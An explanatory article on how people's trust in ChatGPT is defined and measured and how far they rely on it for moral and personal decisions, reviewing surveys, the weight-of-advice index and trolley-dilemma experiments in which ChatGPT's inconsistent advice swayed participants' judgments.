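# Trust in ChatGPT and reliance on it for ethical and personal decisions

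## What trust in a chatbot means and how it is measured

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to produce text. Since OpenAI released it in November 2022, people have asked it for help with code and homework, but also for advice on whether they acted wrongly, whether to keep a promise and whether to leave a partner. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists now study why people trust such answers, why they follow them, and whether trusting an answer is related to following it.

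Trust differs from trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness and reliance. For example, someone agrees to sell a laptop to her uncle for $200, then discovers that she could get $300 for it online, and asks ChatGPT what to do. This dilemma is one of several given to participants in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). ChatGPT's trustworthiness is how far it deserves her reliance on a question like this. Perceived trustworthiness is her opinion of how far it does. Trust is her willingness to depend on the answer when a bad one could make her lose something, here $100 or her uncle's good opinion. Reliance is behaviour, such as changing her mind or writing to her uncle because of what ChatGPT advised.

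These don't always go together. She might think well of ChatGPT and keep the promise anyway, or think poorly of it and still follow its advice because it is late and she wants the matter settled. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons besides trust that people rely on an AI system, including saving time, reducing workload and exploring what it can do.

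### From trust in colleagues to trust in machines

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a theory about workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The truster expects that party to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on it whether or not she can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense requires accepting a risk of loss. An employee who cooperates with a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal is not trusting the colleague, since she has little to lose. Being predictable is not enough to earn trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, employees keep it from him because they can predict his reaction.

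In Mayer and colleagues' model, trust depends on how the truster sees the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust a gifted analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party seems to want to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the other party seems to hold to principles the truster finds acceptable. A shortage of any of the three can undermine trust. For example, a kind mentor who does not understand the company may do real harm to a protégé's career. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. The researchers offered these claims as propositions for later research to test.

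Mayer and colleagues' model of trust only partly fits a chatbot. Their definition is limited to an identifiable party whom the truster sees as acting with volition, and only some users see ChatGPT that way. Ability applies easily to a chatbot, and so does integrity, if it means that the answers follow principles the user accepts. Benevolence is harder to apply because it is unclear whether the goodwill in question is the program's or OpenAI's.

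Lee and See adapted the scheme to machinery in *Trust in automation* (2004). They replaced ability with performance (what the machine does, and how reliably), integrity with process (how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation), and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). They also place trust a step further back from action than Mayer and colleagues do, defining it as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour unless something prevents it, as when an operator trusts the automation and means to use it but has no time to switch it on.

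Lee and See's main concern was calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted an automated navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See's example of distrust is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers that might have helped them. Well-calibrated trust also has to vary with how well the system performs each function. That is hard with ChatGPT, because users type questions about spreadsheets and broken promises into the same box and get answers in the same fluent prose. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that general-purpose models can foster an illusion of universal competence.

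### Competence, consistency and transparency

Users and researchers often cite three qualities to explain why a chatbot does or does not deserve trust, and each must be adapted somewhat before it applies to moral advice.

Competence on the laptop question would mean something like recognizing what bears on the decision, such as that the seller gave her word, that the uncle may have stopped looking elsewhere, and that $100 matters more to some people than to others. The seller already has her facts, and tests of factual knowledge do not measure this kind of competence. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) reproduces accuracy figures that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, but those figures concern facts.

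A chatbot is consistent in the narrow sense if it gives the same answer when a user asks the same question on another day or presents the same facts in a different order. It is consistent in the wide sense if it applies the same principle across cases, so that if a promise decides a case about a laptop, it also decides one about a used car, unless some relevant fact differs. LLMs do not guarantee even narrow consistency. As Carson and colleagues explain, they choose words by probability with a little random variation added, so a sentence beginning "The sun rises in the" usually ends with "east" but occasionally with "bread". Mayer and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of integrity but not a sufficient one, since a person can be consistently selfish.

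Transparency may concern the company or the answer. Carson and colleagues chiefly mean what the company discloses about training data and accuracy. In May 2025 they complained that OpenAI named broad categories of sources but withheld the composition of its dataset. In the answer itself, users see the reasons given for the advice and any doubts expressed. These help them judge the advice, but they are weaker evidence of how the system arrived at it, because an LLM can produce reasons for either side. For example, GPT-4o gave Landes and colleagues four smooth sentences in favour of keeping the promise in the laptop dilemma and four in favour of taking the $300.

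### Ratings, choices and changes of mind

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask about it. Landes and colleagues asked participants to rate the adviser's trustworthiness on a 100-point scale, and asked separately how good the advice was and how reliable the adviser's moral advice was. Such ratings measure perceived trustworthiness, but probably not trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, because a participant who rates a bad adviser highly loses nothing. Kee and Knox argued in 1970 that a study of trust needs meaningful stakes and a truster who is aware of the risk.

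Asking people to choose between advisers comes closer to measuring their willingness to rely on one. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people replies from three chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas. They then asked which of the three, if any, each person would consult about a new task, allow to draft a message, or allow to act on their behalf. People chose none of them 12% of the time for consulting and 38% of the time for acting. Without the option to refuse, the study would have missed this reluctance, because someone can prefer one of three chatbots and still not want it to act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, so the choices still show only what people say they would do.

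To measure reliance, researchers usually have people answer a question, read some advice and answer again. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this design with 400 participants and advice from GPT-4o. They asked for a first answer because people who see the advice alongside the question have less reason to engage with it, which can make over-reliance look more common than it is. The design suits personal questions less well, because many users probably go to a chatbot before they have made up their minds. People may also feel bound to defend a first answer that an experimenter made them give.

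Two answers and a piece of advice on the same numerical scale yield a standard index, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the seller marks her view on the slider that Landes and colleagues used, where −50 is the selfish option (take the $300) and +50 is the altruistic one (keep the promise). She starts at +20. ChatGPT recommends selling online, which the researcher codes as −50, and she ends at −1. She moved 21 of the 70 points between her first answer and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is (−1 − 20) / (−50 − 20) = −21 / −70 = 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean that she kept her original view, and a weight of 1 that she adopted the advice fully.

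A figure of 0.3 is modest by the usual standards. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. But those participants were making numerical estimates, where moving part of the way simply gives a different number. The seller can only sell the laptop once, and her 0.3 took her from favouring her uncle to very slightly favouring the stranger. A group average of 0.3 is also ambiguous, because everyone may have moved 30% of the way, or three in ten may have adopted the advice completely while the rest ignored it.

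There are several situations in which the formula fails or misleads:

- If the advice matches the initial answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. If the two are merely close, small movements give absurd values: someone who starts at −48, hears −50 and ends at −40 gets a weight of −4.
- People who move away from the advice score below 0, and people who overshoot it score above 1. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), an early application of the index to advice from a GPT model, followed the common practice of pulling such values back to the nearest limit. A user whom the advice annoyed into the opposite view then looks the same as one who ignored it.
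- Answers that come as categories have no distances between them. Bo and colleagues could compute the weight when participants guessed the number of beans in a jar, but not when they picked one of five options in a logic question. A plain "keep the promise or sell?" has the same problem, and the most a researcher can do is count the people who switch.
- The advice needs a place on the scale. "It depends how close you are to your uncle" has none. Even clear advice leaves room for judgment: had the researcher coded the recommendation to sell as −30, the seller's same 21 points would have given a weight of 0.42.
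- The formula has room for only one adviser. In a forecasting experiment where participants saw recommendations from two AI systems at once, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) instead fitted a regression, which gave weights of 0.35 to the person's own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 to the two systems.

Advice can also have an effect when its measured weight is zero. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people often left their estimate unchanged when the advice was close to it, and became more confident in it. A seller who already leans towards the $300 may not move the slider when ChatGPT agrees with her, but she may write to her uncle that evening when she would otherwise have hesitated.

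### Algorithm aversion

Before ChatGPT, researchers had noticed that people often prefer a human adviser to a machine even when the machine's advice is just as good. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this preference "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Ibrahim and colleagues class it with under-reliance, because people who ignore accurate recommendations lose the benefit of them. Moral decisions looked like a strong case of algorithm aversion. In 2018 Bigman and Gray reported that people are averse to machines making such decisions.

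ChatGPT only advises the seller, who still makes the decision, but the reluctance extends to advice too. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with more than 2,600 participants, who trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. Landes and colleagues note that this was so even when the advice was identical. The definition is hard to apply to moral advice, because nobody can show that a machine's advice is "as good" as a person's in the way one can for a weather forecast. Experimenters therefore keep the words the same and change only the name attached to them.

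Such studies show aversion in ratings, which may not carry over to behaviour. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), there is growing evidence that moral advice from artificial advisers influences people about as much as advice from humans. If both findings hold, a survey of trust poorly predicts who will follow the advice.

### Over-reliance without an answer key

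Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its quality on the task justifies. Ibrahim and colleagues give the common definition, which covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. The first part is easy to apply when someone can check the answers. Bo and colleagues used logic questions from the American law school admission test, which has an official answer key. A participant over-relied by abandoning a right answer for wrong advice, and under-relied by keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. Participants also estimated the number of jellybeans in jars, where wrong advice could still be worth following. One jar held 856, so advice of 500 would improve a guess of 300. Because the researchers had counted the beans, they could tell whether moving towards the advice would help.

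The laptop question has no agreed correct answer for an experimenter to score against. The seller moved 0.3 of the way towards breaking a promise, and whether that was too far depends on how much the promise weighs against $100, which is what she was asking. Many people would call some answers plainly wrong, but anyone who scores the seller's answer as an error has put their own moral view into the measurement. Ibrahim and colleagues expect over-reliance to be harder to detect in ethical judgments and life choices, and potentially more consequential there. The part of their definition about delegation can be applied without an agreed answer, since someone who lets ChatGPT decide whether to end a marriage may be relying on it too much even if the decision is a good one. But the researcher still has to defend the judgment that the delegation is "undesirable".

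One way researchers assess advice without knowing the right answer is to test whether it is consistent. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* starts from the premise that ChatGPT gives arbitrary advice in a moral dilemma, recommending one course as readily as the other. If the dilemma has a right answer, a researcher can conclude that some people followed bad advice without knowing which ones. Passing the test doesn't show that the advice is good, because a chatbot that told every seller to break every promise would also be consistent.

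Another approach is to test whether the user weighed the reasons or simply adopted the answer. Landes and colleagues compare recommendations that come with good reasons to recommendations without any. They reason that if both influence people equally, the reasons probably didn't cause the influence. That inference is plausible but not certain, because someone who reads only "keep the promise" can think of the reasons herself.

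Researchers can also go back to the seller after a month and ask whether she stands by the decision, or whether she is better off for having consulted the chatbot. These outcomes are closest to what most users want from advice, but they take the most time and money to measure. Her later approval doesn't prove that the decision was good, since people get used to what they have done and find reasons for it. A benefit to her also doesn't show that she met her obligations to others, since she may be $100 richer and content with the result while her uncle still thinks that she cheated him.

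## Which qualities ChatGPT users say they trust

In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) had 115 undergraduates and postgraduates at the University of Edinburgh rate ChatGPT on a set of qualities, then checked which ratings went with high trust. Two-thirds of the students were computer scientists. Bouyzourn and Birch also interviewed four of the students individually. They do not report which model the students used.

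Each student rated their overall trust in ChatGPT from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and said how far they agreed with statements about seven of its qualities. One quality was labelled "risk", but its statements concerned ethical compliance, and a high score was favourable to ChatGPT. Bouyzourn and Birch define trust as "calibrated reliance", but the trust rating doesn't measure whether students relied on ChatGPT or were right to do so.

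| Quality | Average rating (1–5) | Correlation with overall trust | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3.8 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Transparency | 3.6 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Ease of use | 4.0 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Risk (ethical compliance) | 3.2 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Predictability | 3.6 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Reputation | 3.5 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Human-likeness | 3.1 | 0.14 | −0.01 |

The correlations measure how closely each quality on its own is related to trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Students who thought ChatGPT was more expert tended to trust it more, and the same was true to a lesser degree of every other quality except human-likeness. The regression includes all seven qualities and estimates how much each adds to the prediction of trust when the other six stay the same. Only expertise and risk remained statistically significant in the regression. Predictability,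 for example, was correlated with trust but added almost nothing to the prediction, perhaps because students who thought ChatGPT was knowledgeable also expected it to be dependable.

The result for human-likeness is uncertain, because with 115 students, a measured correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.31. The interviews also suggest that users react to human-likeness differently. One student sometimes liked the conversational tone, but another, a linguist whom the researchers called Ella, said that any attempt to seem human made her distrust ChatGPT: "I feel like I'm being tricked". If some users like human-likeness and others dislike it, it can matter to both groups and still show an average effect near zero.

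### Trust in different tasks

The students also rated their trust in ChatGPT for eleven tasks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Summarising (3.05), explaining (3.02) and coding (3.01) scored highest, and entertainment (2.22) and finding sources (2.19) scored lowest. Bouyzourn and Birch think students trust ChatGPT more where they can check the output. A computer science student they call Tom trusted it for debugging because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". Their theory fits coding well but explaining less well, since a student who needs an explanation would find it hard to check.

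Students' average overall trust was about 3.2, higher than their average trust in any single task. This suggests that they did not average their experience of particular tasks to get their overall rating, though the comparison is rough because the two scales used different labels.

Trust in ChatGPT's references had the strongest correlation with overall trust of any task, at 0.31, even though students' average trust in them was low. That low average suggests that many students knew ChatGPT has a record of inventing references. Problem-solving (0.24) and information gathering (0.23) followed, and the other eight tasks showed no significant relationship. Expertise, transparency, ease of use and risk all had stronger correlations with overall trust, so when Bouyzourn and Birch call confidence in referencing the "single strongest correlate of global trust" in their abstract, that is true only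 among the tasks.

Most students rated ChatGPT's references poorly, but those who rated them less poorly tended to trust ChatGPT more in general. Bouyzourn and Birch attribute this correlation to automation bias, a tendency to over-rely on automated output, which they say arises here because the output sounds authoritative and is hard to check. They may be right, but they didn't record whether anyone had used a false reference. One of their interviews suggests another explanation. Ishaan, a postgraduate, looked up ChatGPT's references, found that they did not exist, and stopped trusting it for complex work. If some students had discovered false references and others had not, the first group would give lower ratings for both the references and their general trust, and the correlation would appear even if nobody was over-relying on ChatGPT.

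None of the eleven tasks involved advice about a moral or personal problem. Tom said he would not use ChatGPT for "anything that would be relatively important to my life".

### Users with health questions

For *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, Choudhury and Shamszare (2024) surveyed 607 American adults who used ChatGPT at least monthly. The survey ran in February and March 2023, when respondents were using version 3.5. People trusted ChatGPT more if they expected it to perform well, were satisfied with it and thought its benefits outweighed its risks. The study's statistical model accounted for 65% of the variation in trust.

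Only 44 of the 607 participants used ChatGPT mainly for health questions. In a separate analysis of those 44, people who rated ChatGPT as more competent tended to agree more that it helped them make informed and timely decisions. The data were about 86 times more likely if competence and agreement were correlated than if they were not. Ratings of trustworthiness also correlated with agreement, at 0.68, but ratings of persuasiveness showed no clear link. The best combination of predictors was trustworthiness, believing that the benefits outweigh the risks, intention to keep using ChatGPT, and education. Competence was not in that combination despite its correlation with agreement, and much the same happened with predictability in the Edinburgh study.

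Perceived competence therefore mattered in both surveys when the researchers considered it alone. The results for trustworthiness are harder to compare because the Edinburgh researchers were trying to explain trust, whereas the researchers who surveyed 44 health users treated trustworthiness as one possible reason people said ChatGPT helped them decide. That link is unsurprising, and it doesn't show what made ChatGPT seem trustworthy to them. The closest evidence is that those who found it transparent also tended to find it trustworthy (a correlation of 0.62). With only 44 people and many candidate predictors, a few different respondents could have changed which predictors the researchers identified.

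### One overall impression

Both surveys are based on the assumption that users form separate opinions of ChatGPT's competence, transparency and other qualities. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues provide a way to test this in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. Between March and August 2025, they asked 752 people in the UK to respond to eight statements on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). All of them used an LLM almost daily or relied on one significantly. Each statement began "I trust my primary LLM will" and named one quality, such as giving accurate information or handling personal data securely. The researchers call the scale PT-LLM-8, for "perceived trustworthiness".

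People who gave a high score for accuracy usually gave high scores for fairness, safety and legal compliance as well, and the average correlation between two items was 0.55. Yankouskaya and colleagues then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying opinions that could produce the pattern of answers. In one half of the sample, a single factor accounted for 64% of the variation, and the next added only 8%. They confirmed the one-factor structure in the other half, but only after allowing some pairs of items to be related for reasons other than the shared factor. Even then, one standard measure of misfit was 0.09, and researchers usually want less than 0.08. Yankouskaya and colleagues attribute this to a known upward bias in the measure, but in their simulations a correct model gave values between 0.05 and 0.08 in 95% of cases, so a little of the misfit is probably real.

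The simplest interpretation is that people have one overall impression of their chatbot and base every answer on it. But respondents rated whichever LLM they used most, and someone with a better one might reasonably rate it higher on everything. Eight similar statements in a row, all beginning with "I trust", also encourage similar answers.

Whatever the reason, closely related ratings make it hard to say that one quality matters more than another. Suppose a regression has just two predictors, expertise and transparency. The standardised weight on expertise is

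weight on expertise = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ is the correlation between expertise and trust, r₂ the correlation between transparency and trust, and r₁₂ the correlation between the two qualities. The Edinburgh figures for r₁ and r₂ are 0.55 and 0.44. If r₁₂ is 0.55, the average in the PT-LLM-8 data, expertise gets a weight of 0.44 and transparency only 0.20. A modest difference in correlation has become a ratio of more than two to one. In a sample of 115, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1 or more, so another group of students might have put transparency first. Expertise could also have come out ahead because its statements were better worded, or because "it knows what it is doing" is close to what people mean when they say they trust a tool.

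On average, people gave their LLM 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling their data securely, so they did distinguish between the items. These scores indicate that users have more confidence in a chatbot's range than in its privacy, but not that range contributes more to their trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend the total score as the most reliable measure and advise caution in interpreting single items.

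The number of factors can also depend on the questionnaire. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals’ trust in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a scale with two factors, a feeling of closeness to LLMs and a willingness to rely on them. PT-LLM-8 has no items about closeness, so that factor could not have appeared in its results. People may have a single opinion of how good a chatbot is and a separate feeling of attachment to it. That attachment could matter more for a question about a marriage than for one about a spreadsheet.

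PT-LLM-8 also leaves out ethics. The technical framework it is based on lists "machine ethics" as one of eight dimensions of a trustworthy LLM. Yankouskaya and colleagues replaced this with legal and regulatory compliance because they could not word an ethics item that ordinary users could judge reliably. The replacement is rarely relevant to ethical decisions such as whether to keep a promise to an uncle.

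### Seeing a chatbot as morally capable

For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a convenience sample of 758 people in Malaysia, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20. The researchers described moral dilemmas about matters such as abortion, consent and conflicts between religion and personal choice, and asked respondents to imagine taking them to a chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Respondents then rated such chatbots on six scales, including perceived morality (how far a chatbot can tell right from wrong and make moral judgments) and perceived agency (how far it acts on intentions of its own).

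Ratings of agency, likeability and intelligence were each directly related to perceived morality when the other ratings were held constant, with standardised coefficients of 0.28, 0.21 and 0.20 respectively. A respondent who rated chatbots one standard deviation above average on agency would be expected to rate them 0.28 of a standard deviation above average on morality, other things equal. Liew and colleagues class all three effects as small. Human-likeness and animacy (how alive the chatbot seems) had no significant direct relationship with morality, only an indirect one through agency. People who found chatbots more lifelike credited them with more intention, which was in turn associated with rating them more moral.

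This result seems to conflict only slightly with the Edinburgh finding that human-likeness does not matter, because the path from human-likeness through agency to morality has a coefficient of only 0.04. The simple correlations differ more. Human-likeness correlated with perceived morality at about 0.42 in Malaysia, after correction for measurement error, but with trust at only 0.14 in Edinburgh.

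The two surveys probably measured different things on both sides of the relationship. The Malaysian scale for human-likeness began with five statements, but the researchers dropped two that fitted poorly with the rest, including the most literal one, that chatbots "communicate in a humanlike manner". The remaining three were about whether a chatbot felt natural to interact with, seemed attentive, and responded in a lifelike way. Someone could agree with all three and still, like Ella, dislike a machine that pretends to be a person.

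Perceiving a chatbot as moral is also different from trusting it. One user may trust its moral advice as she trusts a good reference book, without thinking it has a conscience, while another may distrust it because she thinks it has intentions. Liew and colleagues' data suggest that perceived morality and trust are separate. When they added people's general trust in AI to their statistical model, it did not significantly predict perceived morality, and the other results barely changed.

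Respondents in the Malaysian survey rated chatbots in general, without reading a chatbot's answer to a dilemma. They had formed their impressions mostly by using chatbots for coursework and to search for information, though just over half had also used one for personal advice. Experiments in which people judge real advice, such as those comparing ChatGPT with a newspaper ethicist, give better evidence of how competent people find ChatGPT's moral advice.

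### Who trusts chatbots more

Users' personalities were modestly related to their PT-LLM-8 scores, which fits Mayer and colleagues' idea of a general propensity to trust. Agreeable and conscientious people gave their chatbots higher scores, as did people confident of succeeding at what they attempt, while extraverts gave lower scores. Together, the personality measures accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores.

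Experience had a stronger relationship with trust. In Edinburgh, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Among the British users, who were nearly all heavy users already, frequency made no significant difference. How much the chatbot helped in their personal lives was the best predictor of their scores, ahead of help at work. The examples of personal help were things like recipes, schedules and medical reports, so this is also weak evidence about moral advice.

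Understanding LLMs and being skilled at using them appear to be related to trust in opposite ways. Edinburgh students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than those who did not (3.06 against 3.35), a difference that only just reached statistical significance. British users who considered themselves skilled at using their LLM rated it as more trustworthy. These findings are compatible, because someone can be good at writing prompts without knowing why a model invents references. Students who thought AI's effect on society was mainly positive also trusted ChatGPT more, averaging 3.55 against 3.02 for those who thought it mixed.

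For moral advice, the clearest difference is between more and less religious people. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that more religious Americans consult AI chatbots about right and wrong more often, even though the Vatican has warned against substituting artefacts for God. The paper reports two preregistered surveys of Americans, one of 348 people in March 2025 and one of 347 in September 2025. Participants said how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, on scales from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more).

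The correlation between religious practice and seeking moral advice from chatbots was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, so practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The relationship changed little after controlling for age, education, income, social status and political orientation. In both surveys, each extra point of religious practice was associated with 0.30 points more advice-seeking, which gives a predicted difference of 1.8 points between someone who never prays or attends services and someone at the top of the scale. Advice-seeking was less strongly correlated with people's own ratings of how religious they were, at 0.21 and 0.27.

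Most of this seems to reflect a general habit of asking for moral advice. Religious participants also more often consulted the 13 other sources on the list that were neither religious nor AI. In the combined analysis, this habit accounted for about 70% of the relationship in the first survey and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral matters accounted for about another fifth. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker, because in the second survey religious practice no longer significantly predicted the belief once the researchers controlled for age, politics and other factors.

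Belief in chatbots' moral authority is more relevant to trust than religion is. Whatever their religious practice, people who regarded chatbots as trusted moral authorities asked them for moral advice more often. In the second survey, each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale went with about half a point more advice-seeking. Seeing chatbots as human-like also went with more advice-seeking, but not once the researchers accounted for perceived authority and the other factors. It could still have an influence, because if a human manner leads people to grant a chatbot authority, holding authority constant would hide that effect.

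### Cause, behaviour and ethical questions

All these surveys questioned each person once, so they cannot establish which attitude came first. Frequent users may trust ChatGPT because it has served them well, or use it often because they already trusted it, and Bouyzourn and Birch accept that both may be true. Liew and colleagues propose that seeing a chatbot as human-like leads people to see it as having agency, and then as moral. Their data would fit about as well if people first decided that a chatbot gives decent moral advice and then credited it with a mind. To establish cause, researchers would have to change one quality of the chatbot, such as how human it sounds, and keep the advice the same.

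Surveys of current users also miss people who have stopped using ChatGPT. Choudhury and Shamszare recruited people who used ChatGPT at least monthly, and Yankouskaya and colleagues required participants to use an LLM frequently or rely on one. If a quality makes people quit, these surveys will underestimate how much it matters.

None of the researchers observed anyone following or rejecting advice. Zheng and colleagues came closest to measuring behaviour, but they relied on people's own reports of how often they ask a chatbot for moral advice, and they say that asking for it need not lead to following it. A religious participant who consults a chatbot, a sister and two friends may give the chatbot's answer very little weight.

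People's trust in ChatGPT may differ from their trust in a particular piece of its advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) introduced a measure of trust in advice because existing questionnaires covered only general trust in technology and perceived trustworthiness. The same gap exists for ethics. Liew and colleagues asked whether chatbots are capable of moral judgment, and Zheng and colleagues asked whether they are trusted authorities, but neither showed people an answer to a dilemma and asked whether they would be willing to depend on it. A student who rates her trust in ChatGPT four out of five may be thinking of the code it fixed last week, so her rating is weak evidence of whether she would let it decide if she should keep a promise.

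## Inconsistent advice on the trolley problem

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people contradictory moral advice from ChatGPT and tested whether it changed their judgments (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023).

Their experiment used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can hit a switch to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. Most people would hit the switch but not push the stranger. Utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever produces the best total outcome even if it harms someone, tends to favour sacrificing one person in both cases. Deontological advice follows a rule or duty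 even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Kant's rule against using a person merely as a means forbids pushing the stranger, but it is less clear what it implies for the switch.

On 14 December 2022, the researchers asked ChatGPT the same basic question in several wordings, starting a new conversation each time. One prompt was "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" Another asked what the right thing to do was if the user had to choose between letting five people die and sacrificing someone else. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

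These answers show that ChatGPT contradicted itself, but not how often or why. Krügel and colleagues did not separate the effect of the wording from the random variation that can produce different answers to the same question. Their question was also vague, since someone who would hit the switch but not push the stranger could answer it either way, depending on which case came to mind. ChatGPT took a side when a careful adviser would have said that the answer depends on the case.

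### The experiment

A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each participant read one dilemma and a transcript containing one of the six answers. Some transcripts identified the source as ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others attributed the same answers to "a moral advisor". Participants then judged whether sacrificing one person was the right thing to do.

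People who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it, in both dilemmas and whether the transcript named a moral adviser or ChatGPT as the source. In the switch dilemma, the effect was about 3.7 times its standard error for each source, and anything above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. In the bridge dilemma, it was 9.9 times its standard error for the moral adviser and 5.4 times for ChatGPT. The advice also reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. Most people who read the case for pushing the stranger thought it was right, and most who read the case against thought it was wrong, as Ostermaier explained to Jørgensen (2023) in *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*

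These results come from only 767 people, or 41% of those recruited. As planned, the researchers excluded everyone who could not identify both the adviser and the side it had taken after reading the advice. This makes sense for studying advice that people have taken in, but the effect on all readers, including those who skim, is probably smaller. The exclusions may also have biased the comparison, because they were made after people had read the advice. If participants who disagreed with the advice were more likely to misremember which side it took, the remaining sample would include too many people who agreed with it.

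The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice, so it can't show whether arguments for the sacrifice raised approval, arguments against it lowered approval, or both. Ikeda included such a group in a Japanese study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024). Of the 111 people who received no advice, 50.5% thought it right to pull the lever and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger. Another 1,814 people each read an argument by GPT-4 about one of four decisions, including the two trolley dilemmas, and were told it came from either ChatGPT or an expert. Arguments for and against the sacrifice both shifted judgments about pulling the lever. Neither had a significant effect on judgments about pushing the stranger, where the American study had found the larger effect.

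Ostermaier suspected that ChatGPT sways people more when they are unsure what to do. This fits the Japanese results, where people without advice were evenly split on the switch and mostly opposed pushing. It fits the American results less well, unless the Americans were unusually unsure about the bridge. Both studies found that ChatGPT's advice can change moral judgments, but the size of the effect in each dilemma is unsettled.

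### Underestimating the influence

Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said they would. The researchers could check whether participants were right because they had assigned the advice at random. Suppose 60% of those who read the case for pushing approve of pushing, against 30% of those who read the case against. Without advice, the two groups would have given about the same answers, so the 30-point gap is due to the advice. If people could accurately discount its influence, the gap would disappear from their estimates of what they would have decided without it.

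The influence of the advice persisted in both dilemmas, whichever source the transcript named. It shrank significantly only for the moral adviser's advice in the bridge dilemma, where participants recognised some of the influence.

The researchers call this influence subconscious, but that is only one explanation. People who have just read a persuasive argument may find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and sincerely believe they would have thought of it themselves. Others may have known that the advice swayed them but been reluctant to admit it. In either case, self-reports are a poor measure of how much ChatGPT influenced participants. Participants also more readily saw this weakness in others. Only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

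This finding complicates Ikeda's result that people's trust in AI did not predict whether ChatGPT's advice changed their answers. "Personal fear of invalidity", a tendency to struggle with decisions and reconsider them later, did predict it. But Ikeda counted an answer as changed only if the participant said they would have chosen differently without the advice. If people can't tell when advice has influenced them, this method misses much of that influence, and trust could still predict the part it misses.

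### Is it enough to disclose the source?

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people should always know when they are dealing with a bot, but that knowing this is not enough to make them use it responsibly. Their evidence is that advice had nearly the same effect whether or not the transcript named ChatGPT. This is clear enough for the switch dilemma (p = 0.62). For the bridge dilemma, the difference between the sources narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054), and advice from ChatGPT seems to have had the smaller effect. With fewer than 100 people on average for each combination of dilemma, source and side, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from disclosure, but it does show that disclosure did not remove the influence of the advice.

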